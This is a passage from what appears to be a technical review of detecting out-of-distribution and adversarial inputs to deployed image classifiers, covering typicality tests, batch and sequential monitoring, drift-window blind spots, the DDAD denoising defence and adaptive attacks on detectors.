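Giving the detector a list of other things that might appear helped more. Networks such as CLIP can compare an image with the names of the ImageNet classes and with a list of other names, then score it by the share of its similarity that falls on the ImageNet names. Without such a list, the average FPR95 of eight networks was 77.8%. A list of general dictionary words reduced it to 74.6%, a list of close relatives of each class, written by a language model, reduced it to 58.6%, and the correct names of the 655 images reduced it to 13.8%. No operator has the correct names in advance, but the result suggests that the networks' features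 already separate most of these images and that the detector lacks only the right list of alternatives.

Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) point out in *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-hoc OOD Detectors* that the OpenOOD benchmark leaves out adversarial examples. Its results therefore don't measure protection against an attack.

### The detector has to suit the network

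The rankings on these benchmarks also depend on the classifier's training method. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, tested 21 detectors on 56 ResNet-50 models trained on ImageNet with different methods. The type of OOD data, from near to synthetic, explained 34% of the variation in AUROC. The pairing of detector and training method explained another 21%, more than either did alone.

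SCALE, which rescales a network's features, had the best average rank, but only 5.15 out of 21. Both SCALE and ReAct rely on the pattern of large features that standard training produces, and newer training methods change that pattern. Detectors that use distances or broader statistics of the features were steadier, and Krumpl and colleagues recommend them for classifiers trained in unusual ways.

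A more accurate classifier doesn't guarantee better detection either. Detection improved with accuracy up to 76.2%, the level of the standard ResNet-50, then declined slightly. The correlation beyond that point is only −0.08, so the safer conclusion is that extra accuracy stops helping.

The study also separated correctly classified clean images from misclassified ones. The maximum softmax probability distinguished OOD images from correctly classified images with an AUROC of 90.7%, but from misclassified ones with only 67.7%. It mostly reflects the classifier's uncertainty, whatever the cause, which may be useful to an operator who wants to refer likely errors as well as OOD inputs. GRAM, which uses statistics from many layers, scored 89.7% in both comparisons, but did no better than chance at detecting misclassified clean images.

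### High likelihood doesn't make an input typical

Another kind of detector uses a generative model to estimate the probability density p(x) of the training images, and rejects inputs with low density. This rule can fail badly. For example, Glow, a generative model from 2018, gives house numbers from SVHN a higher likelihood than the CIFAR-10 photographs it was trained on.

A biased coin shows how this can happen. If heads comes up 90% of the time, the most likely sequence of 100 flips is all heads, which is about 3.5 billion times as likely as any particular sequence with 90 heads. But about 17 trillion sequences have 90 heads, so that total comes up 13% of the time, while all heads comes up about once in 38,000 attempts. A run of 100 heads is therefore very suspicious, even though no other sequence is more likely.

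The same happens with continuous data. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. If that many values are drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, the density is highest where every value is 0, but samples almost always lie between 53 and 58 units from that point. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, propose that image models behave similarly. A model's typical set is the region its samples come from, and it need not include the points of highest density.

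Song, Song and Ermon (2019), in *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Batch Normalization*, blame poor model fit instead. Suppose the data form two narrow clusters around −1 and 1, and the model is a single normal distribution. The best fit has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so its likelihood is highest at 0, where there are no data. The two explanations are compatible, and both imply that a detector should treat unusually high likelihoods, as well as low ones, as a warning.

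### The typicality test

Nalisnick and colleagues turned this idea into a test for a batch of M inputs:

1. Compute −log p(x) for every training image and take the average, H. This estimates the model's entropy, the value expected for typical data.
2. Draw many random batches of M images, with replacement, from clean images that the model did not train on. For each batch, record how far its average −log p(x) is from H, in either direction.
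3. Set the threshold ε so that 99% of these distances fall below it.
4. For a query batch, raise the alarm if

$$\left|\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}-\log p(x_i)-H\right|>\varepsilon$$

The operator can do the first three steps in advance, so the test doesn't need the reference images at run time, unlike a two-sample test.

The table gives the percentage of OOD batches that the test detected with Glow. FashionMNIST contains small images of clothing, and NotMNIST contains letters. False alarms on clean batches ranged from 0% to 2%.

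| Training data | OOD data | 2 images | 10 | 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 98 | 100 | 100 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 42 | 100 | 100 |
| CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | 64 | 100 | 100 |
| ImageNet | SVHN | 78 | 100 | 100 |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 2 | 20 | 74 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 14 | 100 | 100 |
| FashionMNIST | NotMNIST | 8 | 69 | 100 |

Ten images were often enough where two were not, for the same reason that averaging 50 weak scores worked better than testing them separately. But a larger batch helps only if its average likelihood differs from that of the training data. When Glow was trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged only about 20% of CIFAR-100 batches, even with 150 images in each. Glow probably gives similar likelihoods to small photographs whatever object they show. Nalisnick and colleagues instead attributed the result to CIFAR-10 being a subset of CIFAR-100, which can't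 be right because the two have different classes. That difference is why OpenOOD can use each as a near-OOD set for the other.

The typicality test's results also depend on the generative model. With PixelCNN, the test flagged 1% of NotMNIST batches at every batch size, because the likelihoods of letters and clothing overlapped almost perfectly. An MMD test with a kernel derived from the same model detected every NotMNIST batch of ten images. On MNIST, the typicality test did better, detecting every batch of 25 images while the MMD test detected 59%.

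Song and colleagues used the batch to change the likelihoods themselves, rather than only averaging them. Some generative models contain batch normalisation layers, which subtract a mean from their inputs and divide by a standard deviation. Both normally come from the training data, but the layers can also compute them from the current batch. In a model trained on FashionMNIST, this switch barely affected clothing, which went from 2.92 to 2.94 bits per pixel, where fewer bits mean a higher likelihood. MNIST digits went from 1.74 to 9.47, so they changed from more likely than the clothing to far less likely. Those batches contained only digits, and a few digits among many items of clothing would change the batch's mean and standard deviation much less.

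## Running detectors on a deployed classifier

A deployed system can run a per-input detector and a batch detector together. Suppose a service labels one photograph a second. Each photograph goes through these steps:

1. A per-input detector scores the photograph. If it looks too unlike clean data, the system refers it to a person.
2. If the photograph passes, the classifier labels it and its features join a queue.
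3. When the queue holds 50 photographs, a batch detector compares them with the reference set.
4. If the test finds no difference, the system empties the queue and starts again. If the test raises an alarm, the operator or an automatic rule decides what to do with those 50 photographs and with the traffic that follows.

Zhou and colleagues also describe a sliding window, where the detector retests the most recent inputs as new ones arrive instead of waiting for a fresh set.

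### The cost of waiting for a window

The operator has to decide whether to release labels during the 50 seconds the queue takes to fill. If the system holds them until the test finishes, users wait about 25 seconds on average, but an alarm can stop the whole window. If it releases each label at once, users don't wait, but an alarm may come after 50 wrong answers.

Releasing labels immediately is reasonable when harm builds up over many inputs, as with a spammer who needs to get thousands of images past a filter. It doesn't work when a single bad input can cause serious harm. If an app store approves one piece of malware, the people who install it before the alarm are already harmed. If a bank's voice check accepts one forged recording, the customer's money may be gone. Here only the per-input detector acts in time, unless the operator makes every user wait for a label.

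Slow traffic lengthens the delay. A clinic that takes 20 X-rays an hour needs two and a half hours to fill a window of 50. A sliding window helps somewhat, because it can raise an alarm before the attack fills the window. Ten seconds into an attack on the photograph service, a fifth of the window is adversarial, and USAD flagged 35% of windows with that proportion in Zhou and colleagues' experiments. But a sliding window also requires many more tests.

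### Repeated testing

If an operator runs independent hourly tests at α = 0.05, the chance of at least one false alarm in a day is 1 − 0.95²⁴, or 71%. Testing every 50-second window instead means 1,728 tests and about 86 false alarms a day.

Tests that share a reference set are not fully independent. A two-sample test's 5% limit on false alarms holds on average over all the reference sets the operator might have drawn. An operator who draws an unusual one and keeps it for a year may have a false alarm rate well above 5% throughout.

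The Bonferroni correction can cap the risk for a fixed period. With 24 tests a day, each test gets a level of 0.05/24, or about 0.0021. A permutation test needs at least 479 shuffles to reach a p-value that low. Capping the risk over a year of hourly tests would take about 175,000 shuffles per test.

Dividing the 0.05 level by a fixed number of tests doesn't work for monitoring with no end date. The operator could instead give the k-th test a level of 0.0304/k², since these levels add up to at most about 0.05 however many tests there are. But the level falls to 0.00005 by the 24th test, and the monitor gets less sensitive every hour.

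### Sequential tests

A sequential test instead keeps a running total of the evidence, which the operator can check at any time. One way to build it is to treat monitoring as a series of fair bets. Suppose the operator can find out whether each prediction was right, and wants an alarm if the error rate exceeds 10%. Let e_i be 1 if prediction i was wrong and 0 if it was right. The running total starts at 1 and becomes

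$$W_t=\prod_{i=1}^{t}\bigl(1+2(e_i-0.1)\bigr)$$

Each error multiplies W by 2.8, and each correct prediction multiplies it by 0.8. At an error rate of exactly 10%, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 2.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1, so W does not grow on average. By Ville's inequality, the probability that W ever reaches 20 is then at most 1/20. An operator who raises the alarm at W = 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of a false alarm over the entire life of the system, even when checking after every input.

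If the error rate is 30% from the start, W typically reaches 20 after a little over 20 predictions. At 20%, it takes more than 100. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) proves a similar relation for its own method, where the expected delay depends inversely on how much the average loss has risen.

This simple version reacts slowly to changes that begin late. After 100 predictions at an error rate of 10%, W has typically fallen to about 0.00006. If the error rate then jumps to 30%, W needs about 64 more predictions just to get back to 1. The 2023 method deals with this using confidence sequences, series of intervals that, with high probability, all contain the true value. It computes one sequence forwards from the start of monitoring and another backwards from the present, and raises an alarm when the two no longer overlap. Because the backward sequence starts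 with the most recent data, a long clean history doesn't hide a new change.

### Alarms only when errors rise

The running total W tracks errors, so it avoids the alarms that a two-sample test can raise for harmless changes in the inputs. For the same purpose, *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) uses confidence sequences to test for a significant rise in a model's risk, which may be its error rate or a measure of how well its probabilities match its accuracy.

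The test raises an alarm when the lower confidence bound on a model's error rate in live traffic exceeds the upper confidence bound on its original error rate by more than a set tolerance. Suppose the model had a 5% error rate on its original data, with an upper bound of 6%, and the operator will tolerate a rise of three percentage points. The operator updates the lower bound with every new label and raises the alarm when it exceeds 9%. Because the lower bound comes from a confidence sequence, checking it continuously doesn't increase the false-alarm rate.

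The test needs correct labels, which is a weakness. An operator who can label only one input in 100 would need over 2,000 inputs to collect the 20 or so labels from the example above. At one input a second, that takes more than half an hour, and an attack could be over by then.

In 2022, Tom Ginsberg, Zhongyuan Liang and Rahul Krishnan proposed a test for harmful covariate shift that needs no new labels. They train extra classifiers to agree with the deployed one on its training data and to disagree with it on the new inputs. A classifier that fits training photographs of cats and dogs has little room to disagree about ordinary new photographs of them, but it can easily disagree about cartoons, because the training photographs give much less information about how to label those. The test raises an alarm when the extra classifiers disagree more on the new inputs than on clean ones.

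If classifiers can easily be trained to disagree on a set of inputs, the training data don't determine the answers, but the deployed classifier may still be getting them right. The method also requires training new classifiers for each set of inputs, which would be a burden for a system that tests every minute.

*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) extends Podkopaev and Ramdas's approach by replacing the true errors with the output of a second model that predicts the classifier's errors. This allows continuous monitoring without labels, but the alarm is only as reliable as the second model, which is a serious limitation under attack. If the second model has learned to associate errors with low confidence, it will miss adversarial examples that the classifier labels wrongly with high confidence.

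### Changes in the class mix

An operator who has no labels and relies on a two-sample test can still prevent some alarms about harmless changes by adjusting the reference set. The most common harmless change is probably a new mix of classes. If 10% of the reference photographs are of dogs, and a dog show raises the share among incoming photographs to 40% for a weekend, the test will raise an alarm even though the classifier works as well as before.

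One fix is to match the reference set to the predicted classes. If the classifier labels 40% of the window as dogs, the operator draws a reference set in which the classifier also labels 40% as dogs. This works well when the classifier is nearly always right, but it can fail when errors are common.

The pneumonia model flags 80% of patients with the disease and 1% of everyone else. If prevalence rises from 0.1% in summer to 5% in winter, the share of flagged patients who have pneumonia rises from 7% to 81%. A test that compares flagged X-rays from winter with a reference set of flagged X-rays from summer would still raise an alarm, even though the X-rays of sick patients and of healthy patients have each stayed the same.

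A better fix is to estimate the new prevalence from the model's outputs, as black-box shift detection allows, and then use the true labels of old X-rays to build a reference set with that prevalence. The clinic needs enough old X-rays that show pneumonia. A reference set of 1,000 at 5% prevalence needs 50, but if the clinic has 10,000 summer X-rays, only about ten show the disease.

Either kind of matching also removes some evidence of attacks. If an attacker alters many cat images so that the classifier labels them as dogs, the first visible sign is a surplus of dog labels, which matching removes. The test can then detect the attack only if the altered cat images differ from real dog images in whatever the test measures.

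### Drifts that windows miss

The choice of windows can hide a change completely, however good the test statistic is. In *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection*, Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2025) worked out which drifts (any changes in the data distribution over time) each common arrangement of windows can't detect, even with unlimited data.

Many detectors compare two adjacent sliding windows, such as the last hour and the hour before it. These detectors miss any pattern that repeats once per window length. If an attacker sends adversarial examples for the first 20 minutes of every hour, any one-hour window contains 20 minutes of attack, wherever it starts, so both windows have the same mix of normal and attack traffic. The detector has a chance to catch the attack only when the pattern begins.

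Other detectors keep a fixed reference window from the start of the stream and miss a repeating pattern if its average mix equals that of the window. A third group of detectors expand the reference window to include everything seen so far. These miss any change that ends before the first test if the stream then stays constant at the earlier average.

Detectors that process data in separate chunks have a simpler weakness, because the test ignores the order of inputs within a chunk. If every chunk has the same mix of adversarial and normal inputs, the detector can miss an attack that starts and stops within each chunk.

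Hinder and colleagues checked the theory on artificial streams of 1,000 points, using an MMD permutation test with sliding windows of 100 points. They ran each combination 500 times. The table shows two of their streams.

| Drift | Two adjacent windows | Fixed reference, 100 points | Fixed reference, 150 points | Growing reference, starting at 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats with the length of the window | Missed | Missed | Detected | Detected |
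| Random at first, constant after 100 points | Detected | Missed | Missed | Missed |

When the detectors missed a drift, the smallest p-value in the whole stream was usually above 0.25. The repeating drift was detected with the fixed reference of 150 points because the reference covers one and a half cycles, so its average mix differs from that of a full cycle.

A batch detector with a trusted clean reference set is less vulnerable to repeating attacks than these results may suggest. If the reference set contains no adversarial examples, a later window can have the same average mix only if it contains none either. This removes the blind spot for repeating attacks, at least with enough data, but the blind spot returns if the operator refreshes the reference set from recent traffic to keep up with harmless changes.

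Refreshing the reference also helps a patient attacker. Suppose each window of 50 inputs serves as the reference for the next, and the attacker raises the adversarial share by one percentage point per window, so that half the traffic is adversarial after 50 windows. With the weak score used earlier, which shifts by half a standard deviation under attack, the chance of an alarm at each step is about 5.3%, compared with 5% on clean data.

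Running two arrangements side by side removes many blind spots, because a drift goes undetected only if both miss it. In the table, adjacent windows and a growing reference together detect both streams. Operators can also use a blind spot deliberately. Hinder and colleagues looked for leaks in a water network using its pressure readings, which follow daily and weekly cycles in demand. The detector reacted to weekends when its windows were one day long, but mainly to the leak when they were one week long.

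### Choosing a response

The right response to an alarm depends on its cause, but operators can't tell from the alarm alone whether an attack, a new camera or a surge of photos from a dog show set it off.

| Response | Works best for | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Reject the window | Inputs that users can easily send again | Loses the clean inputs too |
| Refer it to a person | Rare alarms and costly mistakes | Staff time and delay |
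| Slow down or block the source | Attacks from one client | Can hit legitimate heavy users |
| Retrain the classifier | Lasting natural changes | Needs new labels |
| Clean the inputs | Small adversarial changes | Can damage clean inputs |

Staff can check flagged windows by hand if tests are infrequent. Hourly tests at α = 0.05 produce 1.2 false alarms a day on average, so with windows of 50 inputs, staff would check about 60 clean inputs a day.

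Bar-Shalom and colleagues suggest retraining on fresh data after a simple shift, and redesigning the model after a more severe one, such as new classes appearing. Retraining is risky if an attack caused the alarm, because the attacker's inputs may end up in the training data. If the operator uses the classifier's own predictions as labels for the new data, retraining will teach it to repeat the mistakes the attacker caused.

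A batch detector can help by checking the training data. Zhou and colleagues point out that someone who supplies data to a large training pipeline could contaminate whole batches of it. Delay matters much less for this check than for live traffic, since nobody is waiting for an answer.

### Cleaning suspicious batches

DDAD, which sends suspicious batches through a denoising network, is an example of the last response in the table. The version published at the machine-learning conference ICML, *One Stone, Two Birds* (Zhang, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2025), shortens the name to DAD. The details and figures below come from the earlier version.

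The detector and the denoiser both rely on an MMD with a trained kernel:

$$k(x,z)=\bigl[(1-\beta)\,s(x,z)+\beta\bigr]\,q(x,z)$$

Here s is the similarity of the two images' penultimate features, q is a Gaussian kernel, and β is a number between 0 and 1. The β term lets the kernel respond to differences that the features miss. Training adjusts the kernel on clean and adversarial images to maximise the squared MMD divided by its standard deviation, because a high ratio gives high test power.

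Zhang and colleagues train the denoiser on adversarial images with added random noise. They train it to produce images that are close to clean ones, as measured by the trained MMD, and that the classifier labels correctly. They motivate this with an upper bound on the classifier's error on adversarial data, based on the distance between the clean and adversarial distributions.

At run time, the system works as follows:

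1. Collect a batch of 100 inputs.
2. Compute the trained MMD between the batch and a set of clean validation images.
3. If the value is below a fixed threshold, send the batch straight to the classifier.
4. Otherwise, pass the whole batch through the denoiser first.

The batch size comes from tests on batches of 10 to 110 images, in which performance became stable at about 100. At one input a second, a batch of 100 takes 100 seconds to fill but only about a third of a second to process, based on one graphics processor handling 10,000 CIFAR-10 images in 32 seconds. Zhang and colleagues suggest smaller batches when traffic is slow, but their own results show that this makes the system less stable.

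The table shows accuracy on clean images and on attacked images (robust accuracy). The attacker knew the defence and could change each pixel by up to 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. For each of the other two types of defence, the table shows the one with the highest robust accuracy in the comparison.

| Defence | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 robust | ImageNet clean | ImageNet robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
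| DDAD | 94.2 | 67.5 | 78.6 | 53.9 |
| Denoising every input | 90.2 | 55.8 | 70.7 | 42.2 |
| Adversarial training | 87.5 | 63.4 | 64.0 | 35.0 |

Most of the robustness comes from the denoiser. When Zhang and colleagues removed the detector and denoised every CIFAR-10 batch, robust accuracy rose to 71.8%, but clean accuracy fell to 85.1%. Using the detector therefore raises accuracy by nine percentage points on clean batches and lowers it by four on attacked ones. By that measure, the detector is worth having if fewer than about two-thirds of batches are attacked, which should be true of nearly any real service.

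### DDAD on mixed batches

In the main results, every batch was either entirely clean or entirely adversarial. Zhang and colleagues also tested CIFAR-10 batches that mixed clean and adversarial images. The table gives the accuracy of DDAD and of the adversarially trained network with the highest robust accuracy, over all the images in a batch.

| Adversarial share (%) | DDAD | Adversarial training |
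|---|---|---|
| 10 | 91.2 | 85.1 |
| 20 | 87.2 | 82.7 |
| 30 | 81.8 | 80.3 |
| 50 | 77.8 | 75.5 |
| 100 | 67.5 | 63.4 |

DDAD leads throughout, but its lead at low adversarial shares may not hold under a different attack. When 10% of a batch is adversarial, the system usually treats the batch as clean, so the adversarial images reach the classifier without cleaning. The 90 clean images in such a batch contribute at most 84.7 points to the accuracy of 91.2%. The other 6.5 points must come from the ten adversarial images, so the undefended classifier got about 65% of them right.

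That is far too many for an effective attack on an undefended network. This is probably because the attack had optimised the images to defeat the denoiser and the classifier together, which made them weaker against the classifier alone. An attacker who expects their images to share a batch with clean inputs could use an ordinary attack on the classifier instead. If the batch still passed as clean, nearly every adversarial image would succeed, and accuracy would be about 85%, no better than with adversarial training. With 20% adversarial images, it would be about 75%, clearly worse than with adversarial training.

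### A fixed threshold instead of a permutation test

Zhang and colleagues say they set the maximum false-alarm rate at 5%. But at run time DDAD compares the MMD with a fixed threshold instead of running a permutation test. They chose the thresholds, 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and 0.02 for ImageNet, from results on validation data. A fixed threshold doesn't adapt to the batch and the reference set as a permutation test does, so the usual guarantee on the false-alarm rate doesn't apply.

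On CIFAR-10 the exact value hardly matters. Clean accuracy is the same for every threshold from 0.05 to 1.0, and robust accuracy falls only from 67.0% to 64.8%. ImageNet is much less forgiving:

| Threshold | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.015 | 76.6 | 53.8 |
| 0.020 | 78.6 | 53.8 |
| 0.025 | 78.6 | 53.8 |
| 0.030 | 78.6 | 0.5 |

If the MMD threshold is set below 0.020, the system denoises some clean batches. At 0.030, it stops denoising attacked ones and the defence fails completely, so the operator has to keep the threshold within this narrow range. If natural variation in live traffic raised the MMD of clean batches by 0.01, the operator could not raise the threshold by the same amount without losing all protection.

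An operator could set a fixed threshold with a known false-alarm rate by computing the MMD for many clean batches and using the 95th percentile, much as the typicality test uses the 99th. The margin on ImageNet would still be as narrow as before.

### Looking back through a client's queries

The detectors described so far ignore who sent each input, but a sender's history can reveal an attack. An attacker who can't see the classifier's gradients may send one image repeatedly with small changes, using the classifier's outputs to work out which changes help. This search can take thousands of queries. Even if each query looks normal, the series is suspicious because ordinary users rarely submit thousands of versions of one photograph.

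Stateful detection looks for such series. Steven Chen, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner proposed it in 2019:

1. Store a short numerical summary of every query that a client sends.
2. For each new query, find the most similar earlier ones from the same client.
3. Compute the average distance to them.
4. If the average is below a threshold, treat the client as an attacker and block the account.

This can work because two altered versions of one CIFAR-10-sized photograph, each within a budget of 8/255, are at most 3.5 apart, while the unrelated photographs in the earlier example are about 16.6 apart. The difference between these distances is much easier to detect than the tiny difference between a clean photograph and its altered version, and the detector doesn't have to determine whether a photograph is clean or altered.

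Stateful detection can also stop an attack before it succeeds, since the early queries are failed attempts. A batch test on clean-looking features lacks this advantage. But stateful detection does nothing against an attacker who prepares the image on a substitute network and sends it once. An attacker can also spread the queries over many accounts, which forces the operator to compare queries across clients. Some honest clients also send near-identical images, for example from a security camera.

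Sorting traffic by client can help batch tests too. In the earlier calculation, a test needed 5,000 inputs when the attacker supplied only a tenth of the traffic. A separate window for each client removes the dilution, so a single test would need only 50 inputs from the attacker. With 1,000 clients, the Bonferroni correction for 1,000 tests raises the requirement to about 134 inputs, still far below 5,000. This gain also disappears if the attacker sends only a few inputs from each of many accounts.

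### Uses in malware detection and medical imaging

Per-input screening suits malware detection better than a batch alarm, because a single harmful app is enough to do damage. In 2022, Federico Barbero and colleagues described Transcendent, a system that holds back doubtful apps until an expert can examine them. It uses the conformal p-values explained earlier to measure how well a new app fits the class the classifier gave it. Barbero and colleagues evaluated it on five years of malware data. Over such a period, malware authors change their methods, so the apps become less and less like the classifier's training examples and its performance gets worse.

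The malware data mix natural drift with deliberate evasion. Malware writers want to avoid detection, but they mostly try to do so by writing different software, rather than by computing a small change against one classifier. Success on such data is therefore good evidence that a detector can detect new kinds of malware, but weaker evidence that it can detect the attacks in most of the experiments above.

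In hospitals, labels arrive late, mistakes are serious, and most changes in the data have nothing to do with an attacker. In 2024, Ali Kore and colleagues tested three ways of detecting drift on real medical images, including chest X-rays from before and after COVID-19 arrived. They found that tracking a model's performance was a poor substitute for tracking its inputs, because the inputs could change without a matching change in performance. Detection depended heavily on the number of images and the patients' characteristics.

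A hospital also needs to know what kind of change has occurred. If only the prevalence of a disease has changed, adjusting the model's outputs may be enough, whereas a new scanner may require new training data. Mélanie Roschewitz and colleagues, in a study first released in 2024, described a method that distinguishes changes in prevalence, changes in the images, and mixtures of the two. It combines the diagnostic model's outputs with features from a separate network trained on unlabelled images. They reported promising results on chest X-rays, mammograms and photographs of the retina.

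## How detection holds up when the attacker knows the detector

Most of the detection rates so far were measured on attacks such as FGSM and PGD, which are designed to change the classifier's answer without regard to the detector. An adaptive attack is also designed to make its inputs look clean to the detector. Security researchers studied this problem before deep networks became common. Kaya and colleagues cite papers from 2002 and 2006 that described automated ways to disguise an attack on a computer system as normal activity.

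An attacker who knows the detector tries both to fool the network and to evade detection, and may have to give up some success at one to do better at the other. If the two goals conflict strongly enough, evading the detector will make the attack fail, and such an attacker will pose little threat.

### The argument that evasion defeats itself

Grosse and colleagues argued in 2017 that a classifier would label adversarial examples correctly if they followed the same distribution as clean data. The weak point was that classifiers also get some clean inputs wrong. Zhang and colleagues allow for this in the bound behind DDAD:

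$$R_{\text{adv}}\le R_{\text{clean}}+d(P_{\text{clean}},P_{\text{adv}})$$

R is the classifier's error rate on each kind of data, and d is twice the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same set of inputs. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 2 for distributions with no inputs in common. Zhang and colleagues state the bound for two classes and assume that an attack never changes an input's correct label.

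To prove the bound, let W be the set of inputs that the classifier gets wrong. The correct labels are the same in both settings, so W is the same set in both, and the error rate in each setting is the probability of W there. The largest difference in any set's probability between the two settings is d/2, so the error rates differ by at most d/2. The bound therefore holds with d/2 in place of d, for any number of classes.

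Suppose a classifier gets 5% of clean images wrong and an attack raises that to 95%. The probability of error has risen by 0.90, so the distance d between the clean and adversarial distributions is at least 1.8 out of a possible 2. An attack this successful needs a distribution almost completely different from the clean one. Zhang and colleagues conclude that an attacker who reduces the distance to escape detection also reduces the damage, and they suggest this helps explain why batch detectors remain effective against adaptive attacks.

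The bound is correct, but it doesn't support that conclusion. It guarantees only a difference in the probability of W, and nobody can tell which inputs belong to W without knowing their correct labels. A detector without those labels has to rely on some other difference, which the bound doesn't guarantee.

Most modern batch detectors also compare features instead of whole inputs, and the bound fails for features. For example, suppose a classifier is always right on clean images, half of them cats and half dogs. An attacker alters every cat until its features match those of some dog, and every dog until its features match those of some cat. The error rate rises from 0% to 100%, but the batch's features have the same distribution as before, so the distance between the two feature distributions is 0. The proof fails because an altered cat and a real dog can share a feature vector, so the vector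 no longer determines the correct label.

Even for whole inputs, detectors don't measure d. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that d is hard to estimate from a finite sample, and use MMD instead. But MMD can be tiny when d is at its maximum. Suppose clean inputs are numbers between 0 and 1 with two decimal places, and an attacker adds 0.001 to each. The two distributions then have no values in common, so d is 2, its maximum. With a Gaussian kernel and a bandwidth of 1, the squared MMD is less than one millionth. An attacker only needs to reduce the quantity the detector measures, and can leave d as large as the attack requires.

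Kaya and colleagues measured the trade-off between fooling the classifier and evading the detector on a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10. They tested SAMMD, the detector from *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Test is Aware of Adversarial Attacks*, which applies MMD with a learned kernel to penultimate-layer features. When 100% of the adversarial examples fooled the classifier, SAMMD flagged 20% of batches of 300. At 97% success it flagged 6%, close to its false-alarm rate, and at 58% success it flagged 0.3%. Evasion does lower the attacker's success rate, as Zhang and colleagues' argument suggests, but a drop of only three percentage points was enough to escape this detector.

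### Batch tests under adaptive attack

Kaya and colleagues repeated the experiment on six networks and also ran a separate MMD test on each layer's features. Every batch contained only adversarial examples, the easiest case for a batch detector. The table gives detection rates in per cent at α = 0.05. The best-layer column gives the highest rate from any single layer's test.

| Data and network | Attack success | Best layer, 100 inputs | Best layer, 300 | SAMMD, 100 | SAMMD, 300 |
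|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 97 | 3 | 7 | 0 | 6 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 94 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 28 |
| CIFAR-10, MobileNetV2 | 100 | 7 | 9 | 0 | 1 |
| Tiny ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 100 | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Tiny ImageNet, VGG-16 | 100 | 6 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Tiny ImageNet, MobileNetV2 | 100 | 7 | 6 | 0 | 2 |

Apart from SAMMD's 28% on one network, these rates are about what clean batches would produce. The best layer's rates are slightly above 5% because the highest of more than a dozen noisy rates would usually exceed 5% even on clean data. The average over layers was between 1% and 4%. The same detectors caught ordinary attacks every time with fewer than 100 inputs.

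Larger batches improved detection. With 1,000 test inputs and another 1,000 adversarial examples for tuning its kernel, SAMMD flagged 78% of batches on the CIFAR-10 ResNet-50, with a 4% false-alarm rate. The best single-layer test flagged 27%, with a false-alarm rate of about 8%. The attack therefore left a real difference between the distributions, but it raised the number of test inputs needed from about 50 to more than 1,000. If only a tenth of the traffic were adversarial, the inverse-square rule would raise that number to more than 100,000. Kaya and colleagues also doubt that a real defender would have so many adversarial examples for tuning.

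Replacing MMD with a classifier trained to tell old data from new didn't help. The classifier flagged at most 6% of batches, although the attacker had prepared only for MMD. This makes it less likely that the adversarial batches went undetected because of a quirk in one test statistic.

Testing features from a different layer helped only when the attack hadn't accounted for that layer. When the attack accounted for penultimate features alone, SAMMD's detection rate fell to 1% with 100 inputs, but tests on most of the earlier layers still flagged 80% to 100% of batches. When the attack accounted for every layer, no layer's test flagged more than 3%, so keeping the choice of layer secret doesn't help against such an attack.

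Keeping the network itself secret is more useful. Kaya and colleagues made adversarial examples on a substitute network and tried them on a different target network, where only 24% to 46% succeeded. With batches of 100 inputs, the test flagged 20% to 58% of batches using the average layer and 84% to 99% using the best layer. A defender wouldn't know in advance which layer would do best, so the real protection probably lies between those figures. It also depends on the network staying secret, and many services use networks that anyone can download.

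### USAD's results against its designers' attack

USAD, the 2026 detector, combines two statistics. Variance discrepancy (VD) compares how widely the features of the two sets are spread. Perturbation-based covariance discrepancy (PCD) compares how much each image's features vary when the detector adds a little random noise to it. Zhou and colleagues tested both statistics and their combination on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, with a separate adaptive attack on each. The table gives detection rates in per cent, again for entirely adversarial batches.

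| Test | Ordinary PGD, 10 inputs | Adaptive, 10 | Adaptive, 20 | Adaptive, 30 | Adaptive, 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VD | 100 | 19 | 33 | 42 | 61 |
| PCD | 49 | 39 | 71 | 77 | 91 |
| USAD | 100 | 82 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

VD performed better than PCD against the ordinary attack but much worse against the adaptive one. Zhou and colleagues suggest that an attacker can easily restore the normal spread of the features, but can't easily make them stable under noise without losing the attack's effect on the classifier. This would be a real case of the self-defeat that Zhang and colleagues proposed, though it depends on the statistic and not on any general law about distributions. PCD is promising because it may measure a property that an adversarial example must have to fool the classifier.

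At first sight, USAD with 30 inputs beats SAMMD with 1,000. But the two sets of results are not comparable:

- Neither study ran an adaptive attack on the other's detector. Kaya and colleagues' work came four years before USAD, and Zhou and colleagues' table of batch tests under adaptive attack covers only VD, PCD and USAD.
- Kaya and colleagues let the attacker change each pixel about twice as much, which gives more room to evade a detector as well as to fool a classifier.
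- The attack on USAD seems to have been much less thorough. Zhou and colleagues' iterative attacks spent a small fraction of the search effort that Kaya and colleagues' did.
- Kaya and colleagues matched the reference set to the classes that the network predicted, so their tests couldn't use a change in the class mix as evidence.

Results disagree even for ordinary attacks. Kaya and colleagues report that SAMMD detected PGD every time with 30 adversarial examples. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, it detected PGD 65% of the time with 30 examples and 83% with 50. If results for one detector against one kind of attack can vary this much, comparisons across detectors and adaptive attacks have little meaning.

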